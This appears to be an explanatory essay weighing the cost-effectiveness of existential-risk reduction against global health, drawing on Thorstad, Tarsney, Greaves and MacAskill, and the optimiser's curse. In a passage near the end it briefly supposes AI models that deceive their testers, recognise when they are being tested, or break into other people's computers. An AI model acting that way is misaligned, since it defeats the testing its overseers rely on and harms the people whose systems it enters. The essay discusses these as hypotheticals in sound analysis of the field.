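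A grant that lowers this century's risk by 10^-8 saves a billion lives in expectation if 10^17 future lives are at stake. If the risk instead stays at one in six per century, the same grant adds 6 × 10^-8 centuries in expectation, or 600 lives at ten billion lives per century. At $5,000 per life saved, the price for bed nets, the grant would justify spending $5 trillion in the first case and $3 million in the second. Under the second assumption, the grant might still be an excellent use of money, but only if it costs less than $3 million.

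Work done today might also lower the risk in later centuries, but Thorstad finds that this helps less than one might expect. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, would raise that only to about 4.6 centuries. Cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, would raise it to 49, but it is hard to think of a grant or a law that would do this for all later generations.

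Growth matters more, provided the risk is low. The value of each century might grow with the cube of its distance from the present if people spread through space at a constant speed. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times if the risk is 0.2%.

These corrections can greatly raise published cost estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological extinction event by 1%, assuming a population of ten billion for another million years. One of their three models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in the present century,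 the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, that last range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000, so the comparison depends heavily on how dangerous the rest of the future will be.

### Capacity and likely population

The number of people a planet could support is also a poor guide to the number who will live there. Women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In most developed countries, the average has for decades been below two, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. Demographers expect the world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion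 more people would ever be born, even if nothing drives humanity extinct.

The decline might reverse if groups that have many children came to make up most of the population, or if technology made raising children much easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment have not stopped the fall so far. These are good reasons not to expect a reversal soon, but much weaker reasons to rule one out over thousands of years, and a population that averaged slightly more than two children per woman would grow again. Thorstad also points out that digital minds would be more likely than humans to come near the limits of what space can support if somebody programmed them to value expansion.

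### The time of perils

People who think the risk is high today can still expect a very long future if they think the risk will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become much safer.

Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in a million in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about a million more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 10^16 lives, so reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 is again worth a hundred million lives. A time of perils can therefore support Bostrom's original calculation even for someone who accepts everything Thorstad says about recurring risk.

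But the dangerous period has to be short, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk stays at 20% for N centuries and then falls. The table gives his results in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
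| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The middle figure in the first column is the cut of two percentage points, multiplied by the 0.8 probability of surviving one more dangerous century and by the about 999 safe centuries that follow: 0.02 × 0.8 × 999 ≈ 16. With twenty dangerous centuries, humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety, so surviving the first one adds much less.

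Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. It might, for instance, become more united, so that governments cared about everyone's safety, not only their own citizens'. Thorstad replies that several countries contain more than 5% of the world's people. If such a country began to count everyone, its reason to prevent extinction would grow by a factor of twenty at most, whereas a fall in the risk from one in six to one in a million is a factor of more than 100,000.

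Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument using a model of economic growth. As people become richer, they benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, under certain conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it fits the main dangers. Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers from AI and engineered diseases come mostly from new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would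 rather leave the cost to others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* had the impression that the conclusion depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough, which is close to assuming the answer.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand. A Martian colony would offer little protection against an AI system that had taken control of Earth. Colonies many light years apart might have years of warning, but humanity probably won't have them for thousands of years, and a risk of 20% per century would almost certainly have ended human history by then.

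Thorstad leaves open the argument that matters most for AI. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. If so, AI would be both a major danger now and the main route to safety afterwards, and making its arrival safer would be worth far more than removing a risk that comes back every century. For this to hold, the AI must be dangerous enough now for safety work to matter, yet reliable enough later to keep the total risk near one in a million per century for a million centuries. A single entity with that much control could also become a permanent catastrophe. There is no record of comparable systems from which to estimate the chances, so probabilities of 1% and 30% are both hard to refute.

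### Events that cancel what we do today

Later events could cancel the benefit of surviving now. Tarsney includes any event after which it would no longer matter whether humanity had survived the next thousand years, such as a later catastrophe that wipes out humanity, the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth, or the arrival of a civilisation from elsewhere that would have taken our place if we had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). He multiplies the value of survival in each future year by this chance, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the amount by which a $1 million grant changes the probability of survival. He compares this grant with $1 million spent on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life.

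Tarsney deliberately gives the grant a very small effect, raising the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion healthy years of life every year, the benefit lasts for 1/r years on average, so the grant is worth about

(2 × 10^-14) × (6 × 10^9) / r = 0.00012/r healthy years.

That is more than 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^-8, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this a very demanding condition, since the evolution of another intelligent species could plausibly violate it even without a catastrophe.

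If humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the condition is much easier to meet. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so when r is ten times smaller, the benefit lasts ten times as long and reaches about a thousand times as many stars. With one cancelling event every 10,000 years, the grant does about 3 times as much good as the health programme, and with one every 100,000 years it does about 33,000 times as much. The two do equal good when r is 0.000135 per year, roughly 1.3% per century. Tarsney's r applies only to the period more than a thousand years from now, so someone can accept Ord's estimate for this century and still think r will be low enough.

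The threshold is sensitive to how people settle space. Thorstad suggests that colonists would stay on a new planet until it became crowded, perhaps for a thousand years, before moving to the next star about five light years away. Settlement would then advance at half a percent of the speed of light, and r would have to be almost ten times lower for the grant to be the better choice.

### A small credence in a long future

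Nobody knows which of these models is right, and a defender of the argument can use that ignorance in reply. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that the risk will stay at one in six per century, but gives a 0.1% chance to a future in which it falls almost to zero after this century and 10^17 lives follow. The second possibility alone contributes

0.001 × 10^17 = 10^14 lives

to the expected total, about two thousand times as much as the 50 billion lives expected under the first. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 is now worth about a million lives instead of 600. Thorstad's arguments can make the long future much less likely, but they cannot bring its probability down to zero.

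The same thing happens without any very small probability. Suppose someone is equally confident in 10^15 and 10^17 lives. The middle estimate, counting in powers of ten, is 10^16, but the average is

0.5 × 10^15 + 0.5 × 10^17 = 5.05 × 10^16,

about five times the middle. If the two possibilities are 10^13 and 10^19, the middle is still 10^16 but the average is about 5 × 10^18, or 500 times as large. An error of three powers of ten downwards removes almost 10^16 lives from the total, whereas an error of the same size upwards adds almost 10^19. Greater ignorance therefore raises the expected number of lives, even when it is evenly spread in both directions on a scale of powers of ten. Someone who uses the middle estimate in an expected-value calculation has made a mistake.

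Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect on the expected length of the future. If r is the same in every century and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, humanity can expect about 500 more centuries, the average of 4 at the higher risk and 999 at the lower. Calculating from the average risk of about 10% would give only 9. If humanity survives the next ten centuries, the probability that r is 0.1% rises from 50% to 90%.

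However, a longer expected future does not necessarily make reducing the risk more valuable. If the risk r is the same in every century, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century whether r is 20% or 0.1%, because a lower risk makes the expected future longer but leaves the project less risk to remove. Unless the value of later centuries grows, the reply needs some credence in a time of perils, in which the risk is high now and low afterwards.

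Tarsney applies the reply to his own model. He asks how little credence someone could give to the favourable values of each quantity without being overconfident, rather than choosing a single value for each. He suggests at least one in a thousand that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, at least one in a thousand that cancelling events will happen no more than once in a million years. Together these make one chance in a million, which is enough for the grant to do at least 47 times as much good as the health programme. He then adds at least one chance in a million that each star will support Bostrom's 10^25 lives, and at least one in a hundred that settlers will travel at 80% of the speed of light. With these additions, the grant does about 160 billion times as much good. A reviewer of the paper thought the probability of the most extreme assumptions might be as low as 10^-1000.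 Tarsney considers that overconfident, but he admits that nobody can settle the question from the available evidence.

### Whether this is the mugging again

The averaging is correct as a calculation of expected value. Leaving out a long future because it is unlikely would treat its probability as zero, and no one has evidence for that. A credence of 0.1% is also not outlandish, since the scenario requires only a habitable planet, a population like today's and a large fall in risk.

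But the reply does not remove the Pascalian worry. In the example above, the grant produces the vast benefit only if it prevents extinction this century (probability 10^-8) and the long future then follows (probability 10^-3). Both are unlikely, and the probability of both is 10^-11. Anyone unwilling to let a person die for one chance in a hundred million has even more reason to object to one chance in a hundred billion. The second small probability is easy to miss because the calculation includes it in the number of lives at stake.

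Larger scenarios resemble Pascal's mugging more closely. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance to 10^17 lives, one in a billion to 10^36, and one in a quadrillion to 10^52. These contribute 10^14, 10^27 and 10^37 lives to the expected total. The largest future dominates although it has the least evidence behind it, and it would still dominate if its probability were a billion times smaller. Pascal made the same mistake with the mugger when he gave a probability for magical powers without checking that it fell as the promises grew. Tarsney's figure of 160 billion is an example, because nearly all of it comes from a combination of assumptions to which he gives one chance in a trillion, before counting the tiny probability that the grant makes any difference.

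Tarsney suggests a rough way to measure how much a choice depends on such possibilities. The method is to list the outcomes of each option from worst to best, remove the same small amount of probability from both ends, and see how much must be removed before a different option becomes the best. On pessimistic assumptions, he thinks, removing 10^-18 or less could eliminate the advantage of reducing existential risk. Someone who thinks that a long and populous future is more likely than not, and that the $1 million grant lowers the risk by 10^-7, might have to remove 10^-8 or more. He does not claim to know how small a probability has to be before we may ignore it.

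The average also has to include futures that are worse than extinction. Tarsney's lower bounds hold only if the less favourable possibilities for life around other stars are not bad on balance. If someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to 10^25 happy minds per star and the same chance to 10^25 miserable ones, the two cancel, and this source adds no vast benefit. Both probabilities are little more than guesses, and a small difference between them decides whether the expected value is hugely positive or hugely negative.

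A credence in 10^17 lives on Earth is easier to defend than any of these, because it does not depend on simulated minds or travel between stars. If a government programme lowered the risk by one in a thousand and there were a 10% chance of a long future, the probability that the programme would secure that future would be one in ten thousand. For a single grant that lowers the risk by one in 100 million, the probability would be one in a billion.

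## How much one grant or career can change the risk

The risk difference is the least reliable number in the argument from large numbers because nobody can observe it. We know roughly how many lives bed nets save because researchers have compared places that received nets with places that did not. A similar trial for extinction would need many copies of the world, some with the safety work and some without. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in risk from 10% to 9%, it would need about 13,500 copies in each group. Surviving the century would be weak evidence that the work had helped, since humanity would probably have survived anyway.

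Estimates of how much one grant or career can change the risk come from models and judgement. Most of them multiply a baseline risk by the fraction of it that a large programme would remove, then divide by the programme's cost. Surveys and historical records give some guide to the baseline risk, and the cost can be estimated by ordinary budgeting, but there is hardly any evidence about the fraction removed.

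### Where the published estimates come from

The figure that later writers borrow most often comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of this century's risk of extinction from biological weapons. They began with a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They extended the cost to a century. For extinction, they replaced the 20% with 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical treatment. The 1% is a cautious assumption that isn't based on any data about extinction.

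"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimated the baseline risk in three ways. The first used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The second multiplied the chance that research on dangerous viruses would start a pandemic by a one in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would end humanity, a figure the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The third extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. In the terrorism data, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, and the paper assumed that this pattern continues up to attacks that kill billions. The estimates range from about 1.6 in a million to 2% per century, a factor of more than 12,000.

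Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare extinction with smaller biological threats. The $250 billion hardly affects that comparison, because the same sum appears on both sides, but it matters a great deal in the comparisons others have made with bed nets. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the 1% with a 3% risk of biological catastrophe and gets a cost of $104,167 for each present life saved. It then points out that the 1% is conservative, and its table puts the cost at about $1,000. Several later calculations reuse the same 1%, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

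Also in 2017, Benjamin Todd wrote *The case for reducing existential risks* for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He estimated that spending $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point, for example from 4% to 3%. Tarsney, who cites the figure, thinks that estimates of this kind involve even more guesswork than estimates of the baseline risk. Both 2017 figures predate today's AI systems.

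*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) starts with asteroids, where the evidence is much better than for AI. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill still had to guess two inputs. They assume that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with warning we could reduce that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by 5 × 10^-16 for every $100 spent.

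For AI safety they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence". They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is well below most surveys of experts, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The risk difference is then

10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5,

or one in 100,000 per billion dollars. The critical essay *Against longtermism* quotes an earlier version of the paper in which the same reduction of 0.001% follows the word "Suppose". The later version derives the number from two estimates, but the estimate of 1% has no more data behind it than the supposition had.

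That figure also applies to a field with very little money. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation focused on advanced AI, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their argument and are unsure whether the argument would still hold if the world spent 10% of its income on such causes. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

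More recent work on AI still does not establish how much one grant or career can change the risk. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, describes an economic model of how much governments should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. The model assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending would halve it, but the newsletter acknowledges that nobody knows how effective any measure would be. Another post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collects the "bars" for existential risk work, meaning the smallest reduction in risk per dollar that would justify funding it. The median bar is 2.17 × 10^-13, but nobody has checked whether the grants meet it. The post also criticises people in this area for making little use of empirical evidence or detailed models.

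The table converts these estimates into the same unit.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk per dollar |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10^-21 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, preventing pandemics | 2 × 10^-18 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, asteroid survey up to 2012 | 5 × 10^-18 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 10^-14 |
| 80,000 Hours, all extinction risks | 10^-13 |
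| Median funding bar | 2 × 10^-13 |

The lowest estimate is for finding the remaining large asteroids, where the evidence about the danger is unusually good. The estimate is low partly because the danger is small, about one in 150 million over the next century for asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. Another reason is that astronomers would quickly notice if someone greatly overestimated what a telescope survey could achieve, whereas there is no similar check on a guess about AI safety.

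### Four lives per dollar

Tarsney combines the 2017 biosecurity figure with deliberately low values for the other inputs. He takes a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, the median answer from a group of forecasters with good records on short-term questions. He supposes that biotechnology accounts for 10% of it, and that $250 billion would remove 1% of that part. If every dollar does the same amount of good, one dollar lowers the risk of extinction by

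(0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01) / (2.5 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^-17.

If 10^17 future lives are at stake, biosecurity spending would save 4 lives per dollar in expectation, or one life for every 25 cents. GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that the most cost-effective health programme it had found, which gives children vitamin A, saves a life for about $3,500. The same amount spent on biosecurity would save 14,000 lives in expectation.

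Changing one input at a time shows which of them could reverse this result.

| Change to the calculation | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $0.25 |
| Extinction risk is 6%, the median among specialists | 24 | $0.04 |
| Biotechnology accounts for 1% of the risk | 0.4 | $2.50 |
| Biological risk is 1 in 22,000, from the two lower 2017 models | 0.18 | $5.50 |
| $250 billion removes 0.01% of the biological risk | 0.04 | $25 |
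| $250 billion removes 0.0001% of it | 0.0004 | $2,500 |
| 10^14 lives are at stake | 0.004 | $250 |
| Extinction risk stays at 1% every century, with ten billion people | 0.00004 | $25,000 |

Disagreements about the baseline risk change the answer by a factor of ten or twenty, which is far too little to reverse the comparison. Only the number of future lives at stake and the fraction of the risk removed could plausibly do that. If 10^17 lives are at stake, the health programme does better only if spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove less than about one part in 1.4 million of the biological risk. That would be an extremely poor return, so ordinary pessimism about biosecurity does not defeat the argument.

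The fraction of the risk removed matters much more if the future is shorter. In the last row, where the risk recurs every century, biosecurity costs about seven times as much per life as vitamin A. It would cost less only if the $250 billion removed more than about 7% of the biological risk instead of 1%, and nobody has evidence that can distinguish between those two figures.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of how much each dollar spent on AI safety reduces risk is 250 times Tarsney's estimate for biosecurity. If they are right, AI safety spending would save a life for about $1,700, even if the total risk stayed at one in six every century and the population stayed at ten billion. Anyone who accepts their estimate barely needs to assume a vast future, so the case depends on whether $1 billion really would prevent one in a hundred AI catastrophes.

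### From a programme to one person

The calculation gives a donor with $3,500 a proportional share of the effect of a $250 billion programme. This is reasonable as an average, even if most small donations change nothing. Greaves and MacAskill think early donations probably do better than average, because sensible funders choose the best projects first. By their AI estimate, a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by 10^-10. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that AI safety had many easy projects, since researchers did not yet agree on its basic ideas.

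Greaves and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics. A further difficulty with careers is that someone else might do the job. If a laboratory hires one researcher over another who is nearly as good, the first researcher's choice of career changes the risk only by the difference between them, plus whatever good the second does elsewhere. The effect is larger if the laboratory would otherwise leave the post empty.

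Tarsney points to people who had an enormous effect, such as Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops may have saved more than a billion people from starvation, and Viktor Zhdanov, who proposed the campaign that eradicated smallpox. He also notes that researchers have found a few health programmes to be vastly more cost-effective than the rest. He infers that the chance of success may fall more slowly than the size of the benefit rises. If saving 100 million lives is only 100,000 times as hard as saving 100, the more ambitious project has the higher expected value.

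The careers of Borlaug and Zhdanov are weak evidence about what one career in AI safety can achieve. They are famous because they succeeded, and to estimate the odds we would also need to know how many people tried something similar and failed. Other people might have developed better wheat or organised the smallpox campaign a few years later. Doctors could also track progress against smallpox by counting cases, but nobody can observe whether a researcher has prevented an extinction.

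### Guesses without a lower limit

Suppose someone would otherwise give $1 million to health charities over her career and save about 290 lives. If 10^17 future lives are at stake, she does more good in AI safety if her work lowers the risk by more than 2.9 × 10^-15. She may pessimistically estimate her influence at one in a million, or perhaps one in ten billion. Both estimates are far above that threshold, but she has no good reason to rule out a true value of 10^-16, which is below it.

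People can judge the difference between one in ten and one in a hundred from experience. They can understand a lottery's odds of one in ten million because they know how many combinations there are. Without such a calculation, 10^-15 and 10^-25 both feel "almost impossible", although only the first is near the threshold.

The difficulty grows with the stakes. If she decides 10^52 lives are possible, the threshold falls to about 3 × 10^-50, but she will probably still guess that her influence is around one in ten billion. She chose that number to be modest, but it has become a lower limit she never argued for, and it is now far above the threshold.

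Breaking the guess into steps helps a little. Suppose she gives each of five steps a one in ten chance: she finds a suitable job, she discovers something important, developers use it, it prevents a catastrophe, and nobody else would have discovered it in time. The product is 10^-5. If each chance is really one in a hundred, the product is 10^-10, which is 100,000 times smaller. Small errors in the same direction multiply into a large one, and she may also have left out a step.

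A better method starts with everybody's efforts together. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. Suppose that spending a whole year's output on preventing extinction would lower the risk by one percentage point. The average effect is then

0.01 / 10^14 = 10^-16 per dollar,

and if returns diminish, the first dollars do better than that. This provides a lower limit that people can argue about sensibly, because it depends on whether humanity could reduce the risk at all if it made an enormous effort. Nobody could defend buying a pint to save the world in this way. But the average covers good and useless projects alike, so it supports work on the problem in general much better than it supports any particular grant. It also assumes that the spending lowers the risk.

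### When safety work may raise the risk

An action's risk difference is p − q, where p is the probability that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen and q is the probability that it causes one that would otherwise not happen. Quoting p alone can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose p is 10^-10 and q is 9 × 10^-11. The difference is 10^-11, so with 10^17 lives at stake the action saves a million lives in expectation. If q is instead 1.1 × 10^-10, the action loses a million lives in expectation. The two values of q differ by about a fifth, and no one can estimate such probabilities that precisely.

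Safety work could do harm, but each way it might do so has an equally plausible opposite. A technique that makes an AI system easier to control also makes it more useful, so a company might release the system sooner, but controllable systems might also replace dangerous ones. Warnings about the power of future AI might persuade a government to race for it, or they might lead to treaties. Strict rules in one country could move development to another with weaker rules, or other countries might copy the strict rules.

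The commenter who doubted that AI safety had easy projects was also unsure whether past efforts, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view seems right for research that tests systems for dangerous faults, but less obviously right for work that helps a company build more capable systems.

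A larger future multiplies the possible harm from a grant or career by the same factor as the possible benefit. If we cannot tell whether the grant or career is more likely to reduce the risk or to increase it, we have no more reason to act when 10^52 lives are at stake than when 10^17 are.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general version of this problem "cluelessness". Almost anything we do affects the distant future. Someone who goes to one shop instead of another may delay a stranger by a few seconds, which can change when that stranger conceives a child and therefore which child is born. Over centuries, the choice of shop will change who exists.

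Hilary Greaves has argued that the unknown effects of our actions should not trouble us in everyday choices. Going to one shop rather than another could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could the reverse, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The unknown effects therefore cancel out in expectation. Greaves treats a choice as harder when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety seems to be such a case. One argument is that a technique will prevent accidents and another is that it will speed up deployment. These arguments are different in kind, so we cannot assume that they balance.

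Bed nets raise the same problem. Saving children changes the size of a country's population, its economy and its politics, and those changes may last for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave such effects out of their figure for bed nets. Someone who worries about cluelessness therefore can't avoid it by switching back to global health, unless she has a reason to give distant effects less weight or to think they cancel out.

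Greaves and MacAskill also consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would probably have overlooked science and industry. We may be making mistakes as serious as theirs. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a rational person can include a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still choose on the evidence she has. This is a fair defence of the person making the decision, but it gives her little help with the estimate, since she still has to decide whether the unknown possibilities make her project look better or worse.

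One response is to stop using exact probabilities and represent a person's uncertainty as a set of probability assignments, all reasonable given her evidence. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose the estimates of a grant's effect range from −10^-15 to 10^-14 per dollar. With 10^17 lives at stake, the grant's expected value ranges from a loss of 100 lives per dollar to a gain of 1,000. The grant does better than the health programme on some assignments and worse on others, so neither is better. They are not equally good either, because doubling the grant's effect would still not make either one better.

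If the estimates ranged from 10^-17 to 10^-14 instead, the grant would save between one and 1,000 lives per dollar and would be the better choice under every estimate in that range. Imprecision therefore defeats the argument for the grant only if the range extends almost to zero or below it. Uncertainty about whether the grant does harm matters much more than uncertainty about how much good it does.

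The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that this approach has consequences well beyond existential risk. He thinks that once we count long-run effects, it may leave us unable to rank even charities whose immediate benefits are very unequal. Some readers will accept that conclusion, while others will see it as a reason to reject the approach.

Greaves and MacAskill do not reject imprecise probabilities, but they deny that the reasonable range is wide enough to undermine their argument. For AI safety to save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets, they say, someone would have to believe that only 10^14 future lives are at stake, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets at the price they use. They consider this combination unreasonable, but they are more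 confident that it is wrong as a single best estimate than that it lies outside every reasonable range.

Their example leaves out the possibility of harm. All three inputs are positive, so the result must be positive too. Someone who thinks AI safety work might raise the risk does not need such extreme numbers to favor bed nets. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, as they assume in their main calculation, and 10^14 lives are at stake, bed nets do better if $1 billion removes less than 0.00025% of the risk. That estimate is very pessimistic if the work can only help, but ordinary if its benefits and harms nearly cancel.

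Greaves and MacAskill also reply that uncertainty can itself be a reason to fund research. If nobody knows which projects would reduce the risk, a study that found out could make all later spending more effective. A society could also invest its money until a good opportunity appeared. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that part of the money stayed invested for 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's held $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill say that anyone who rejects their argument because the risk is intractable would have to be nearly certain that no useful project exists now and that none will ever be found.

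Research helps when it can produce relevant evidence, as it did when astronomers looked for asteroids. It is less clear what study could show that a particular kind of AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction. Saving the money makes sense only if the best opportunities come later, and someone who expects the decisive developments in AI within a few years cannot wait 200 years.

### What influence on AI development can tell us

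People can influence how companies develop AI. By 2026, companies had paused training and held back releases because of safety concerns, and legislatures had passed laws covering the most capable systems. Anyone who thought that outside pressure or safety research could never affect the leading developers should raise their estimate of tractability. To estimate how much such events change the risk, we would need to answer several more questions.

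Suppose researchers develop a training method that reduces how often a model deceives its testers from 10% of trials to 1%, and other teams can repeat the result. To reduce the risk of extinction, the method must also work on more capable models, including those that can recognise a test, and the developers of the most dangerous systems must use it. It must remove the kind of deception that would have led to catastrophe, and no one else can have been about to find an equally good method. A tenfold fall in the rate of deception could therefore mean a large fall in the risk or none at all.

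A pause in training is even harder to interpret. If a company stops for two weeks and fixes a serious fault, the world may be safer. If it resumes without changing anything, it has only delayed the danger by two weeks, and a less careful competitor may have caught up. The pause may also have nothing to do with a donor who funded a safety institute, for example if the company stopped because its own system broke into someone else's computers. Such an accident may be a reason to raise the baseline risk, so the same event can be evidence both that companies will respond to danger and that the danger is greater than we thought.

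Laws leave clearer records. Investigators can check whether companies carry out the tests a law requires, how often the tests find dangerous faults, and whether the companies fix them. They can also compare companies the law covers with those it doesn't. If the tests found faults that the companies had missed, we would have good evidence that the law prevented some accidents. Estimating how much it reduced the risk of extinction would still depend on judgement, because nobody knows what fraction of such faults would have threatened humanity, or whether the law encouraged some developers to move elsewhere.

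## Why the highest estimates tend to be too high

Someone who guesses how much a grant would lower the risk of extinction may guess too high or too low. If she makes a hundred such guesses and funds the project with the highest, that guess tends to be too high, because projects she has overrated are more likely to rank first. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, occurs even when each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

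### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of her estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If she always chooses the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value, she will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Her average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2.5 with a hundred.

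The curse does not depend on the bell curve, or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate W and the option that is really best B. Then

estimate of W − value of W ≥ estimate of W − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B.

The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as W, and the second because W has at least as high an estimate as B. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, and that error averages zero. The average disappointment with W therefore cannot be below zero.

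Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The paper put her average disappointment at 0.22, but a reader noticed an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54. The disappointment almost disappears, at 0.07, only when the true values are about three standard deviations apart.

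The highest estimate is less likely to be too high when all the estimates share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will then choose an option she has overrated. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too high only half the time and is right on average. When the estimates for two AI safety grants both assume 10^17 future lives, an error in that number cannot make one grant look better than the other. It can still make both look better than bed nets, because the estimate for bed nets does not use that number.

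The optimiser's curse is one kind of Goodhart effect, in which selecting hard on a proxy weakens its link to the goal. Here the estimate is the proxy and the true value is the goal. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of AI alignment, called this kind "regressional" after regression to the mean, which is why the student with the best mark in one exam usually does slightly worse in the next. The optimiser's curse happens even if everyone is honest, unlike the kinds of Goodhart effect that arise when people change their behaviour to improve a score.

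### When the curse changes the choice

In a blog post with the same title, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the optimiser's decisions can be good even though the forecast of how well they will turn out is too high. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the projects come from the same population, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet. A funder who has to give $1 million to one of three similar AI safety projects can choose the one with the highest estimate and ignore the curse. She makes a mistake only if she then uses that estimate to decide how much AI safety should get in total, or whether bed nets would have been a better use of the money.

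Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates as the noisy measurements they are and combine them with a prior. Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t, and an estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation s. The best guess at the project's true value, its posterior mean, is

x × t² / (t² + s²).

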